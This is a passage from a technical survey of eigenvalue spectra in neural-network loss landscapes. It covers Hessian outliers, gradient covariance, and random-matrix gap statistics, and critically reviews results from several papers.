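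On ImageNet, he followed the means $g_{cc'}$ through training. At first they clustered by the hypothetical label $c'$, and after 10 to 18 passes through the data they clustered by the true class $c$. The early pattern follows from the formula for $g_{ic'}$, because an untrained network predicts much the same probabilities for every image, so $p_i-e_{c'}$ depends mainly on $c'$. Clustering by true class appears only once the network has learned something about the classes.

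The structure of a single layer helps explain the class means. Each entry of an example's gradient with respect to a weight matrix is the product of an incoming activity and an error signal from the layers above. Papyan found that multiplying a class's mean activities and mean errors in the same way approximates the class's mean gradient. KFAC, an approximation to $G$ used in some optimisers, forms its product from averages over all classes, and its outliers were far from the true ones. Averaging the factors separately for each class brought the outliers much closer, especially in the deeper layers.

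### Fort and Ganguli's random model

Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, build a random matrix with this kind of clustering. They drop the residual matrix and write the gradient of output $k$ at example $i$ as $m_k + E_{ik}$, where $m_k$ is shared by all examples and $E_{ik}$ is specific to one. (They call the outputs before the softmax logits, and these vectors logit gradients.) If the deviations are independent of the predictions, the cross terms average out and

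$$H \approx \sum_{k,l}P_{kl}\,m_km_l^\top + \text{noise},\qquad P = \frac1N\sum_i\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\big).$$

This is a spiked model. The shared gradients supply the low-rank signal, and the deviations supply the bulk.

The simulations have 10 classes, 300 examples and 1,000 parameters. All entries of the shared part $m_k$ and the deviations $E_{ik}$ are independent Gaussians, and the standard deviation for $E_{ik}$ is 0.7 times that for $m_k$. Two gradients of the same output then have an average cosine of $1/(1+0.7^2) = 0.67$. The outputs are also independent Gaussians, with a standard deviation of 15, and labels are assigned so that the accuracy is 95%.

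The model reproduces four observations about real classifiers:

- The Hessian has a bulk and a few outliers, because the shared gradients are large compared with the deviations.
- The loss gradient lies mostly in the space of the leading eigenvectors (the covariance of the gradients raises the same issue), since the vectors $m_k$ enter both.
- The largest eigenvalue rises and then falls during training. The vectors $m_k$ grow, which raises it, but the predictions also become more confident, which shrinks $P$ and eventually wins.
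- The ratio of the Hessian's trace to its norm falls as the weights grow. Earlier experiments had linked a high ratio to successful training inside a random low-dimensional slice of parameter space.

Fort and Ganguli measured output gradients in real fully connected and convolutional networks. Even before training, gradients of the same output on different examples had a high average cosine, and gradients of different outputs were nearly perpendicular. The cosine was slightly higher among examples whose true class matched the output. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the variance of the outputs and the length of their gradients both increased during training.

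They assumed the rest: Gaussian entries, independence between gradients and predictions, and negligible second derivatives of the outputs. They chose the ratio 0.7 to match the measured cosines and set the growth over training by hand. The existence of outliers therefore follows from a quantity they measured separately, which explains more than observing the outliers in a spectrum would. But they never put the measured values for a particular network into the model and compared the predicted outlier positions with the actual ones.

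The simulated Hessian has nine outliers for its ten classes. Fort and Ganguli say that shared gradients of unequal length would produce the tenth, but do not show the result. In the formula above, unequal lengths cannot produce it. Adding the same constant to every output leaves the softmax unchanged, so $P$ has rank at most $C-1$ and the signal has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. A tenth outlier requires output gradients that differ between true classes, as they do in Papyan's decomposition.

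### Deriving the outliers from collapsed features

Garrod and Keating (2026) derive the class structure rather than assume it in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*. They start from neural collapse, a pattern seen in classifiers trained long past the point where they fit the training data. In the last hidden layer, all examples of a class end up with nearly the same activities, and the class means are spread as far apart as possible. Deep neural collapse is the same pattern in several layers.

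The model replaces the early layers of the network with a freely trainable feature vector for each training example, on the assumption that a sufficiently large network could produce any features it needed. These vectors feed into $L$ linear layers. The loss is squared error plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared weights and features. Earlier work proved that every global minimum of this model is fully collapsed if the width is at least $C$ and $\lambda$ is small enough.

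Once the features have collapsed, the Hessian of a single layer is easy to calculate. Take three classes. Let the features entering the layer be $a\,u_1$, $a\,u_2$ and $a\,u_3$, where the $u_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The layers above it turn three perpendicular unit vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ into the three outputs, each multiplied by $b$. If we change the layer's weights by a matrix $\Delta$, output $c'$ changes by $ab\,v_{c'}^\top\Delta u_c$ on every example of class $c$. The average over the three classes of the squared change is

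$$\frac{a^2b^2}{3}\sum_{c,c'}\big(v_{c'}^\top\Delta u_c\big)^2.$$

With three classes, there are nine equal nonzero eigenvalues, one for each pairing of a class with an output, and the rest are zero. In general there are $C^2$ nonzero eigenvalues for $C$ classes. These are the eigenvalues of the layer's full Hessian, because a linear network's output has no second derivatives within a layer. According to Garrod and Keating, with $n_c$ examples per class, each outlier tends to $1/(C\,n_c^{1/(L+1)})$ as the penalty becomes weak. For three classes, 1,000 examples per class and two linear layers ($L=2$), this limit is $1/30$.

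Cross-entropy makes the outliers unequal. When the network gives each wrong class a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the outputs on an example of class $c$ change by $\delta$, the softmax weights make the curvature approximately $\varepsilon\sum_{c'\neq c}(\delta_c-\delta_{c'})^2$. Under cross-entropy, the linear model's class means sum to zero, so with three classes they lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. The layer then has two independent input directions and two independent output directions, which give four nonzero eigenvalues in the ratio 3:2:2:1. The largest corresponds to raising the confidence on all three classes at once.

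Garrod and Keating find $(C-1)^2$ nonzero eigenvalues in general, but they put the observed number at $C^2$. They attribute the difference to ReLU, which tends to make the class means perpendicular instead of centred on zero. The calculation is easy to repeat for perpendicular means because each class then contributes separately. With three classes, each class contributes a curvature of 3 for raising the correct output relative to the two wrong ones, 1 for moving the two wrong outputs apart, and 0 for shifting all three together. This gives six nonzero eigenvalues, not $C^2=9$. For $C$ classes there are $C$ outliers, each $C$ times as large as the other $C(C-2)$ nonzero eigenvalues.

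| Collapsed model | Nonzero eigenvalues, 3 classes | Nonzero eigenvalues, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | nine, all equal | 100, all equal |
| Cross-entropy, centred means | 3, 2, 2, 1 | one of 10, nine of 9, 71 of 1 |
| Cross-entropy, perpendicular means | 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 | ten of 10, 80 of 1 |

The entries are relative sizes, in units that differ between squared loss and cross-entropy. The last row exactly matches the counts that Papyan's decomposition allows, 10 from $G_{\text{class}}$ and 80 from $G_{\text{cross}}$. An observed total of $C^2$ is probably approximate, because a collapsed dataset acts like $C$ examples, and under cross-entropy each contributes at most $C-1$ directions, for a total of at most $C(C-1)$.

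Garrod and Keating tested the squared-loss version on MNIST, replacing the free features with a ResNet-20 followed by fully connected layers. Early in training, the directions built from pairs of class means became eigenvectors of an intermediate layer's Hessian, and the expected 100 outliers appeared. The outliers became closer in size as training continued, but did not become equal. The same pattern appeared, with more noise, when the upper layers used ReLU and the penalty applied only to the weights, as in ordinary training.

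The theory is less complete for the networks people use in practice. With ReLU or cross-entropy, collapse isn't guaranteed to be the global minimum, so Garrod and Keating assume that training reaches it. Their result for the Hessian of the whole network requires the number of collapsed layers to go to infinity and the blocks of the Hessian to have similar sizes. The model has no scatter within classes, so it puts the bulk at zero. It also doesn't reproduce the single outlier that is often much larger than the rest, which Papyan attributes to the mean over all classes. In the ten-class calculations, the largest eigenvalue is either 11% larger than the next or equal to it.

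### What unstructured Gaussian data lack

In Pennington and Worah's model, the inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution. If we divide them at random into ten classes, the average Jacobian is the same in every class, up to sampling noise, so the class means add no directions beyond those of the overall mean. Any outliers come from activation means, which distinguish between outputs but not between classes. The number of outliers is therefore weak evidence of class structure, and outliers also occur in regression, where there are no classes. Papyan's subtraction is much stronger evidence because it uses the true classes.

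Giving the inputs class structure can produce genuine predictions, at least before training. Suppose there are two equally common classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and independent noise of unit variance around each. Take a linear network with random weights, squared loss, unlimited data and far fewer outputs than hidden units. The inputs have second-moment matrix $\Sigma = I+\mu\mu^\top$. Repeating the earlier calculation for linear networks, we find that each output contributes the eigenvalues of

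$$\Sigma^{1/2}\big(I+W_1^\top W_1\big)\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

The bulk runs from 1 to 5. By the same reasoning as for an additive spike, an outlier lies where $\lambda g(\lambda) = (1+\|\mu\|^2)/\|\mu\|^2$, with $g$ the Stieltjes transform of $I+W_1^\top W_1$. At the edge of the bulk, $\lambda g(\lambda) = 2.5$, so outliers appear only if $\|\mu\|^2 > 2/3$. At $\|\mu\|^2 = 4$ there is one outlier per output, near 10.7. The number and position of the outliers both follow from the data and the architecture, so they can be predicted without looking at the spectrum first.

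This calculation no longer applies after training, because $W_1$ and $W_2$ have changed in response to the class means, so the strength of the class signal in the Jacobian is a result of training. Sagun and colleagues leave it as an unknown covariance, Papyan measures it, and Fort and Ganguli set it to a typical measured value. In all three cases, a low-rank signal can account for the outliers of a trained network but does not predict their positions from the data. Garrod and Keating predict the number and relative sizes of the outliers, but they derive them from the geometry of a fully trained solution, without using a random matrix.

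## The covariance of the gradients

Papyan's decomposition of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ uses the gradient that each example would have under every possible label. Training uses only $g_n$, the gradient for the true label. The second-moment matrix of these gradients is $M = \frac1N\sum_n g_ng_n^\top$. $M$ contains the same Jacobians as $G$ but weights them by the prediction errors, so its spectrum can be very different.

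### When the two matrices agree

Take a classifier with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a single output. Let $p_n$ be the predicted probability of label 1 and $J_n$ the gradient of the output, written as a row. With cross-entropy loss,

$$M = \frac1N\sum_n (p_n-y_n)^2\,J_n^\top J_n,\qquad G = \frac1N\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,J_n^\top J_n.$$

Suppose the model's probabilities are correct, so that the label of example $n$ is 1 with probability $p_n$. The true labels then have the same distribution as labels drawn from the model, so the expected value of $M$ is the Fisher matrix, which equals $G$. The expected value of $p_n-y_n$ is zero, so the residual matrix averages to zero and the expected Hessian is $G$ too. For $M$ and the Hessian to be close to $G$, the probabilities must be right for each input, and there must be enough examples for the averages to settle.

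Training breaks this condition. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2019) uses logistic regression as an example, where $J_n$ is the input. The table gives the two weights for one example, where $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

| $q$ | Weight in $M$, $(1-q)^2$ | Weight in $G$, $q(1-q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
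| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

At $q = 0.01$ the model is confidently wrong. The loss there is steep but almost linear, so the gradient is close to its maximum length and the curvature is small. The curvature is the same as for an equally confident correct prediction, where the loss is nearly flat.

If the model is 99% confident on 100 examples and gets 99 of them right, the average weight in $M$ is 0.0099, equal to the average weight in $G$. The one wrong example supplies 99% of the weight in $M$. Once training corrects that example, the average weight in $M$ drops to 0.0001, while the average weight in $G$ stays at 0.0099. A network that fits all its training labels makes fewer errors on them than its probabilities imply, so $M$ becomes much smaller than $G$. With squared loss, a perfect fit makes $M$ zero but does not make $G$ zero, as in the two-parameter network $f =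 aw$.

The directions of the outliers can still agree. Suppose a classifier gives the true class probability $q$ on every training example. The identity behind Papyan's decomposition then implies that the mean gradient of class $c$ is $-\frac{1-q}{q}\,g_c$, where $g_c$ is the vector for that class in $G_{\text{class}}$. The class means therefore give $M$ outliers in the same directions as those of $G_{\text{class}}$, but $(1-q)/q^2$ times as large, which is about 1% at $q = 0.99$.

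### Subtracting the mean gradient

The covariance of the gradients is $K = M - \bar g\bar g^\top$, where $\bar g$ is the mean gradient. $K$ and $M$ differ by a rank-one matrix, so their bulks have the same limiting density, and subtracting the mean can remove at most one outlier. At a critical point $\bar g$ is zero, so $K = M$.

For a classifier, $K$ splits into scatter within classes and scatter between the class means. The between-class part has rank at most $C-1$ for $C$ classes. Subtracting the mean of the loss gradients therefore leaves most of the class outliers. Karakida and colleagues instead subtracted a separate mean for each output, which removed all the large outliers of their random networks.

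The mean matters more for mini-batches than for single examples. Averaging $m$ independently chosen examples divides the covariance by $m$ but leaves the mean unchanged, so the second-moment matrix of mini-batch gradients is $K/m + \bar g\bar g^\top$. Batches of 128 therefore make the mean term 128 times larger relative to the covariance term.

### Measured spectra

Li and colleagues computed complete spectra of $M$ and the Hessian for small ReLU networks. Their synthetic dataset had 100 training examples from ten Gaussian clusters, one per class, and they repeated each training run 10,000 times. $M$ had roughly ten large eigenvalues, and the rest were close to zero. The large eigenvalues of both matrices rose slightly at first and then fell, usually faster in $M$.

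With correct labels, nearly all the eigenvalues of $M$ had vanished by the end of training. When 15% of the labels were random, a few remained, but they were at most a tenth as large as the top eigenvalues of the Hessian. The same gap appeared in networks with three hidden layers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Yet the top ten eigenvectors of $M$ and of the Hessian spanned almost the same space throughout training, as the calculation with class means suggests.

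*The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues, 2020) measured the covariance $K$ in larger models, including a four-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet on ImageNet, and the language model BERT. At first, the largest eigenvalues of $K$ and the Hessian rose together. After the Hessian's largest eigenvalue peaked, further growth in $K$ no longer coincided with growth in the Hessian. Examples that the model gets wrong with high confidence would have this effect, but the experiment does not isolate them.

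The step size changed both matrices. In the convolutional network, the highest values during training were as follows.

| Step size | Largest eigenvalue of $K$ | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 3.30 | 211 |

The two columns are on different scales because $K$ here is the covariance of mini-batch gradients. The smaller step size also produced more outliers in both spectra. Training with smaller batches lowered the largest eigenvalue of $K$, even when Jastrzębski and colleagues measured it with a fixed batch size.

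We can learn little about the bulk from these measurements. For most models, Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated $K$ from only 25 mini-batch gradients, which gives at most 24 nonzero eigenvalues. If the gradients were pure noise in a space of very high dimension, they would be nearly perpendicular and the 24 eigenvalues would be almost equal. In the convolutional network trained with a step size of 0.1, the smallest of them was never more than 37% of the largest. This spread is evidence of structure in the gradients, but 24 eigenvalues are too few to test a predicted density.

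Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, compared the eigenvectors of $K$ and the Hessian directly. In a fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both matrices had nine clear outliers for ten classes, and the two sets of eigenvectors spanned nearly the same space. The differences between each class's mean gradient and the overall mean gradient also spanned this space. The overall mean gradient was much shorter than the class means, so subtracting it made little difference.

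In a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, neither matrix had a clear gap between outliers and bulk. The overlap between the class differences and the Hessian's top nine eigenvectors was only about 0.6, where 1 means that they span the same space. The top directions therefore often agree, but not always.

Even if the eigenvectors of $K$ and the Hessian agree, their eigenvalues may not be proportional. If $K$ were proportional to the Hessian, the variance of the gradients along a Hessian eigenvector would be proportional to its eigenvalue. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, cite recent evidence that the variance instead grows as a power of the eigenvalue, with an exponent between 1 and 2.

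### The gradient and the top Hessian eigenvectors

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) measured the share of the full-dataset gradient's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the top $C$ Hessian eigenvectors. The experiments used mini-batches to train a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The share started small and rose close to 1 early in training. The top eigenvectors kept changing, but the space they spanned stayed roughly the same over hundreds of steps or more.

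For a wider range of models, they used a measure that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient $\bar g$ and $H\bar g$. If the curvature outside the top space is negligible, the share is at least the square of this cosine. The cosine was 0.96 for a fully connected network on MNIST and 0.86 after they randomised the labels, which implies shares of at least 92% and 74%. It was 0.99 in a regression task, so the alignment doesn't require classes.

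### What random weights predict

The one-hidden-layer theory gives $G$ at random weights. For squared loss, the gradient is $\frac1N\sum_n J_n^\top r_n$, where $r_n$ is the prediction error on example $n$, so to get the gradient from the theory we also need an assumption about the errors.

The simplest is that they are independent noise of variance $s^2$, as in Pennington and Worah's one-step descent experiment. Then $M$ has expectation $s^2G$, so the predicted spectrum of $G$ also describes $M$ if there are enough examples. The gradient has covariance $s^2G/N$, so its expected squared length along each eigenvector is proportional to the eigenvalue. In the earlier example, a plain ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units and ten outputs, the eigenvalues sum to about 10,000, of which the ten outliers contribute about 1,590. On average, these ten directions contain 16% of the gradient's squared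 length, compared with 0.001% for a random direction in parameter space. The gradient is therefore partly aligned with them before any learning, but only because of the outliers, which the limiting density omits.

If each output also has an average error of 0.1, with unit-variance noise and 50,000 examples, the share rises to about 99%, because averaging over the examples nearly cancels the noise but not the average error. The gradient can also lie entirely in the bulk. When the vector of all the errors is an eigenvector of the neural tangent kernel with a nonzero eigenvalue, the gradient points exactly along the corresponding eigenvector of $G$, which may be any of those in the bulk. The spectrum of $G$ is the same in all these cases, so it cannot determine the gradient's direction.

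Training shrinks some errors much faster than others. While the Jacobian stays nearly constant, a step of size $\eta$ on the full dataset multiplies the error belonging to an eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the errors belonging to the ReLU network's outlier eigenvalues at 159 shrink by a factor of about 38,000 in 20 steps, while an error at $\lambda = 0.01$ shrinks by only 0.2%. The gradient should therefore move out of the top directions, which is the opposite of what Gur-Ari and colleagues observed.

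### Does training need these directions?

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, traced the difference to mini-batch noise. When they switched from mini-batches to the full dataset, with a small step size, the alignment quickly disappeared. It returned as soon as they switched back. (At large step sizes, where the top eigenvalue hovers near $2/\eta$, the gradient aligned with the top directions even on the full dataset.)

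They illustrate the mechanism with the loss $\frac12(1000x^2+y^2)$, which is the average of two losses that differ by $\pm100xy$. Each step of size 0.0001 uses one of the two at random. The update for $x$ is then $x \to 0.9x \pm 0.01y$, so $x$ keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about $0.023y$. This displacement, multiplied by the curvature of 1,000, gives a gradient of about $23y$ in the steep direction, compared with $y$ in the flat one. The steep direction accounts for more than 99% of the gradient's squared length, yet moving along it cannot bring the loss below $\frac12y^2$. If each step uses both losses, $x$ decays to zero and the gradient ends up pointing along the flat direction.

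Song and colleagues then tested the same idea in real networks. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer until the top directions held more than 90% of the gradient's squared length. The training loss stopped falling when they restricted every later update to these directions, but fell as fast as in ordinary training when they removed these directions instead. The convolutional network had reached an accuracy of only about 53% at the switch, so this was not an effect of the last stage of training.

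Dimlioglu and colleagues found the same pattern when four workers trained separately for five steps at a time and then averaged their weights. Training stalled when updates were restricted to the top directions, while updates without those directions worked nearly as well as full updates.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analyse the effect for quadratic losses with gradient noise. Consider one direction with curvature $\lambda$, distance $d$ from the minimum and noise variance $\kappa^2$. A step changes the expected squared distance to $(1-\eta\lambda)^2d^2+\eta^2\kappa^2$, so the expected loss falls only if

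$$\eta < \frac{2\lambda d^2}{\lambda^2d^2+\kappa^2}.$$

As $d$ shrinks, the right-hand side goes to zero. In steep directions, training soon reaches a distance at which the current step size no longer helps, while in flat directions it still has far to go. Deng and colleagues prove that if the top and bulk eigenvalues are far enough apart, some step sizes raise the expected loss along the top directions and lower it in the bulk.

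The steep directions still affect whether training is stable. *BSFA* (2025), which scales the two parts of each update separately, reports that larger steps in the bulk speed up training, while smaller steps along the steep directions make it smoother. Removing the steep directions from the updates is riskier from the first step than late in training. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained without them from the start on a subset of CIFAR-10 often matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary training when they converged, but at larger step sizes the loss frequently diverged early.

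## The spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues

The semicircle and Marchenko-Pastur laws do not fit the bulk of the spectrum in trained networks. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, argue that this does not rule out random-matrix theory. In small networks, as in atomic nuclei, the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues looked like those of a random matrix even though the eigenvalue density was not a semicircle.

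### Comparing gaps when the densities differ

Two matrices with very different spectral densities can have the same gap statistics once the gaps are divided by their local average. In a spectrum of 10,000 eigenvalues, ten neighbours are a thousandth of the total. The density hardly changes over so short a range, so it affects only the average size of the gaps there.

Unfolding removes this remaining effect by replacing each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ with $P\,F(\lambda_i)$, where $F(\lambda)$ is the average fraction of eigenvalues below $\lambda$. The gaps then average 1 everywhere in the spectrum, and their histogram is the nearest-neighbour spacing distribution.

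Wigner's formula for this distribution comes from $2\times2$ matrices. If the diagonal entries are $a$ and $c$ and the off-diagonal entry is $b$, the gap is $\sqrt{(a-c)^2+(2b)^2}$. In the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, $a-c$ and $2b$ are independent Gaussians with equal variance, so the gap is the distance of a random point in the plane from the origin. It is close to zero only if both numbers are small at once, which is why close pairs are rare. Rescaling the average gap to 1 gives

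$$p(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

The formula is exact only for $2\times2$ matrices but very accurate for large ones. The spacings between independently placed eigenvalues instead follow $p(s) = e^{-s}$, which is largest at zero.

Unfolding requires an estimate of $F$, and a poor estimate distorts the gaps. The ratio of two adjacent gaps avoids this problem because the local density cancels. Atas, Bogomolny and colleagues (2012), in *The distribution of the ratio of consecutive level spacings*, used $3\times3$ matrices to derive an approximate formula for the ratio $r$ in the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble:

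$$p(r) = \frac{27}{8}\cdot\frac{r+r^2}{(1+r+r^2)^{5/2}}.$$

For independent eigenvalues, $p(r) = 1/(1+r)^2$. The table shows how far apart the two cases are.

| | Gaussian orthogonal ensemble | Independent eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps below a tenth of the average | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Gaps above three times the average | 0.09% | 5.0% |
| Average of the smaller adjacent gap divided by the larger | 0.531 | 0.386 |

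### The measurements

The Lanczos estimates used for large networks do not resolve single gaps, so Baskerville and colleagues chose models small enough to compute every eigenvalue.

| Model | Data | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST | 7,850 |
| Two hidden layers (10 and 100 units) | MNIST | 9,960 |
| Three hidden layers (10, 100 and 100 units) | MNIST | 20,060 |
| Logistic regression on features from a trained ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | about 5,130 |
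| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | about 19,200 |
| Three hidden layers (100, 100 and 50 units) | Bike | 16,601 |

The paper gives 9,860 for the second model, but the model's layer widths imply 9,960. The network for the Bike dataset predicts the number of bicycle rentals from 13 features using squared loss. For this network, the paper also studies the Gauss-Newton matrix. None of the networks has exactly one hidden layer.

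They computed unfolded gaps for batches of 64 examples, using two thirds of the batches to estimate $F$ and the rest for the histogram. They computed ratios for batches and, for some models, for whole datasets. The histograms followed the random-matrix curves closely for every model, including the Bike network's Gauss-Newton matrix, although the eigenvalue densities were far from semicircular. They judged the agreement by eye and gave no measure of fit.

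For the MNIST models and the ResNet features, they saw no difference between training and test data, between batches and whole datasets, or between trained and untrained models. We therefore can't learn anything from the gaps about what training did to these Hessians.

### Eigenvalues that should be zero

Many eigenvalues of these matrices are exactly zero, and the fit fails if they are all kept. Baskerville and colleagues dropped eigenvalues smaller than $10^{-20}$ in magnitude. That cutoff is probably too low, because rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can put an eigenvalue that should be zero well above it, leaving that eigenvalue in the histogram.

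In the largest MNIST network, changing the first layer's weights in a direction perpendicular to all 64 images in a batch does not change the loss on that batch. At least 7,210 of the 20,060 eigenvalues (36%) are therefore exactly zero. Yet the share of eigenvalues below the cutoff ranged from 29% to 40% across 157 batches, so in some batches more than a thousand eigenvalues that should have been zero must have been above the cutoff.

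The effect is larger for the ResNet features. With ten classes, 64 examples give the Hessian of logistic regression at most 576 nonzero eigenvalues, so nearly 90% of its eigenvalues should be zero. In the paper's appendix, the unfolded gaps for this model match Wigner's formula even without a cutoff. Most of the gaps in that histogram therefore seem to come from rounding errors, which also behave like a random matrix.

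The ratios for the whole dataset are better evidence, because only about 10% of the eigenvalues have to be zero there. The Gauss-Newton result is weaker evidence. With one output and batches of 64, at most 64 of the 16,601 eigenvalues are nonzero, so each batch gives at most 62 genuine ratios. If $10^{-20}$ was the only filter, ratios produced by rounding errors may have outnumbered the genuine ones here as well.

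### Why so many matrices agree

We would learn little about neural networks even from a close match, because a small amount of noise is enough to produce these gaps. *Bulk Universality for Generalized Wigner Matrices With Few Moments* (2016) summarises the result that a diagonal matrix with sufficiently regular entries acquires the local statistics of the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble once we add a small independent Gaussian matrix. *Convergence of local statistics of Dyson Brownian motion* (2015) shows how little noise is needed.

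For example, if a million eigenvalues are spread independently over the interval from 0 to 1, the average gap is $10^{-6}$. Adding a Gaussian symmetric matrix whose entries have standard deviation $10^{-5}$ moves no eigenvalue by more than about 0.02, because the added matrix's own eigenvalues lie between about −0.02 and 0.02. The density therefore looks almost the same. But the standard deviation of the added entries is ten times the average gap, and neighbouring eigenvalues now repel each other. *Local Correlation and Gap Statistics under Dyson Brownian Motion for Covariance Matrices* (Yang, 2017) proves similar results for covariance matrices, which have the same form as the Gauss-Newton matrix.

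The same pattern appears in data alone. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, computed the pixel covariance matrices of several image collections, including FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The eigenvalues follow power laws, far from the Marchenko-Pastur law, but the gaps between them and the ratios of neighbouring gaps match the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble. The match appears once there are about as many images as pixels. *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (2023) reports the same ratios for data from turbulent flows and for pure noise.

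The covariance matrix of a collection of photographs has the same pattern of gaps between eigenvalues as the network experiments, even though photographs have no training dynamics. This undermines Baskerville and colleagues' suggestion, made by analogy with chaotic quantum systems, that repelling eigenvalues indicate that a network's training dynamics cannot be reduced to a smaller set of equations.

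Gaps can also look random in a matrix that contains learned information. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, examined the singular values of weight matrices in trained image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG19. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between two cumulative distributions, did not reject Wigner's formula at the 5% level for any layer they tested. Yet the singular vectors with the largest singular values differed clearly from random ones, which suggests that those vectors hold learned information. They also point out that a network that had fully learned its task by perfectly copying a "teacher" with random weights would pass every such test.

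Baskerville and colleagues also give an example in which Hessians of random Gaussian loss functions have different average densities but the same spacing ratios. In the basic version, this agreement is automatic. By the paper's covariance formula, each Hessian is a Gaussian orthogonal matrix plus a random multiple of the identity, so its density is a semicircle with a random shift. Averaging over 100 matrices blurs the semicircle, but the ratios still agree because a shift leaves every gap between eigenvalues unchanged.

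### Networks whose eigenvalues should not repel

The gap test can still fail when a symmetry splits a matrix into separate blocks. Eigenvalues from different blocks do not repel, so pooling many blocks makes the gaps look independent. Atas and colleagues note that each block needs its own analysis.

In a linear one-hidden-layer network with uncorrelated inputs, each nonzero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix is a sum $a+b$, where $a$ is a squared singular value of one weight matrix and $b$ is a squared singular value of the other. With Gaussian weights and width 128, there are 16,384 sums between 0 and 8, so the average gap is about 0.0005. Sums with the same $a$ repel each other, but they are about 0.03 apart, with about 64 unrelated sums in between. The gap distribution should therefore be close to $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the gap divided by the average gap, even though the weights are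 random.

The same should happen in the residual matrix of a wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network. This matrix has one block per hidden unit, so most neighbouring eigenvalues come from different blocks.

A nonlinear activation probably restores the repulsion between neighbouring eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The terms missing from the two-by-two form of Pennington and Worah's density barely change it, but at width 128 they shift a typical eigenvalue by nearly 200 times the average gap in the linear case. An approximation can therefore be accurate for the bulk of the spectrum but completely wrong about the gaps between eigenvalues.

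Repulsion between the eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian is thus evidence that the matrix does not break into many unrelated blocks. This supports using random-matrix methods that need only local assumptions, but it is not evidence for any particular distribution of weights, data or errors.

### Predicting outliers from weaker assumptions

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, use such methods to predict how outliers depend on batch size. They write the Hessian of a batch of $b$ examples as

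$$H_b = A + s(b)\,X.$$

Here $A$ is the Hessian averaged over the whole data distribution, $X$ is a random noise matrix, and $s(b)$ shrinks as the batch grows. The matrix $A$ has a few large eigenvalues $\theta_j$, and most of the others are close to zero. The spectral density of $X$ can have almost any shape, so the model does not require a semicircle.

The main assumption is that the components of the eigenvectors of $X$ along any fixed direction behave like independent Gaussians of variance $1/P$, a property called quantum unique ergodicity. Baskerville and colleagues argue that this is enough for free addition, without a uniformly random rotation.

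The spike condition $g(\lambda) = 1/\theta$ then puts an outlier at $\lambda = \theta+\mathcal R(1/\theta)$, where $\mathcal R$ is the R-transform of the noise. The first two terms of $\mathcal R$ contain the mean $m$ and the variance $v$ of the eigenvalues of $X$:

$$\lambda \approx \theta + s(b)\,m + \frac{s(b)^2\,v}{\theta}.$$

When $m = 0$, this is the formula for a spiked Wigner matrix. The fitted version adds a term in $1/\theta^2$ to account for the small nonzero eigenvalues of $A$.

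They tested it on a WideResNet-28×10 (a network with skip connections) and a VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-100, and on a fully connected network trained on MNIST. At regular intervals during training, they averaged each of the top five eigenvalues over ten random batches at each of several batch sizes. Each fit had nine adjustable numbers: five values of $\theta$, three constants shared by all the outliers, and an exponent $\upsilon$ in $s(b) = b^{-\upsilon}$. For given $\theta$ and $\upsilon$, they computed the shared constants by linear regression. They fitted the $\theta$ values by gradient descent and chose the best $\upsilon$ of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9.

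The eigenvalue spacings of all three networks matched the formula very well before training. The fit for the residual network soon worsened but was good again by the end of training. The fit for the VGG-16 was reasonable until about epoch 225 (an epoch is one pass through the data) but had failed almost completely by epoch 300. The fit for the fully connected network was already poor after one epoch.

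Baskerville and colleagues conjecture that residual networks agree better because skip connections make their loss surfaces smoother and easier to optimise. They add that the fully connected network may be too small to show high-dimensional effects. They tested neither explanation. One way to test the first would be to remove the skip connections and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

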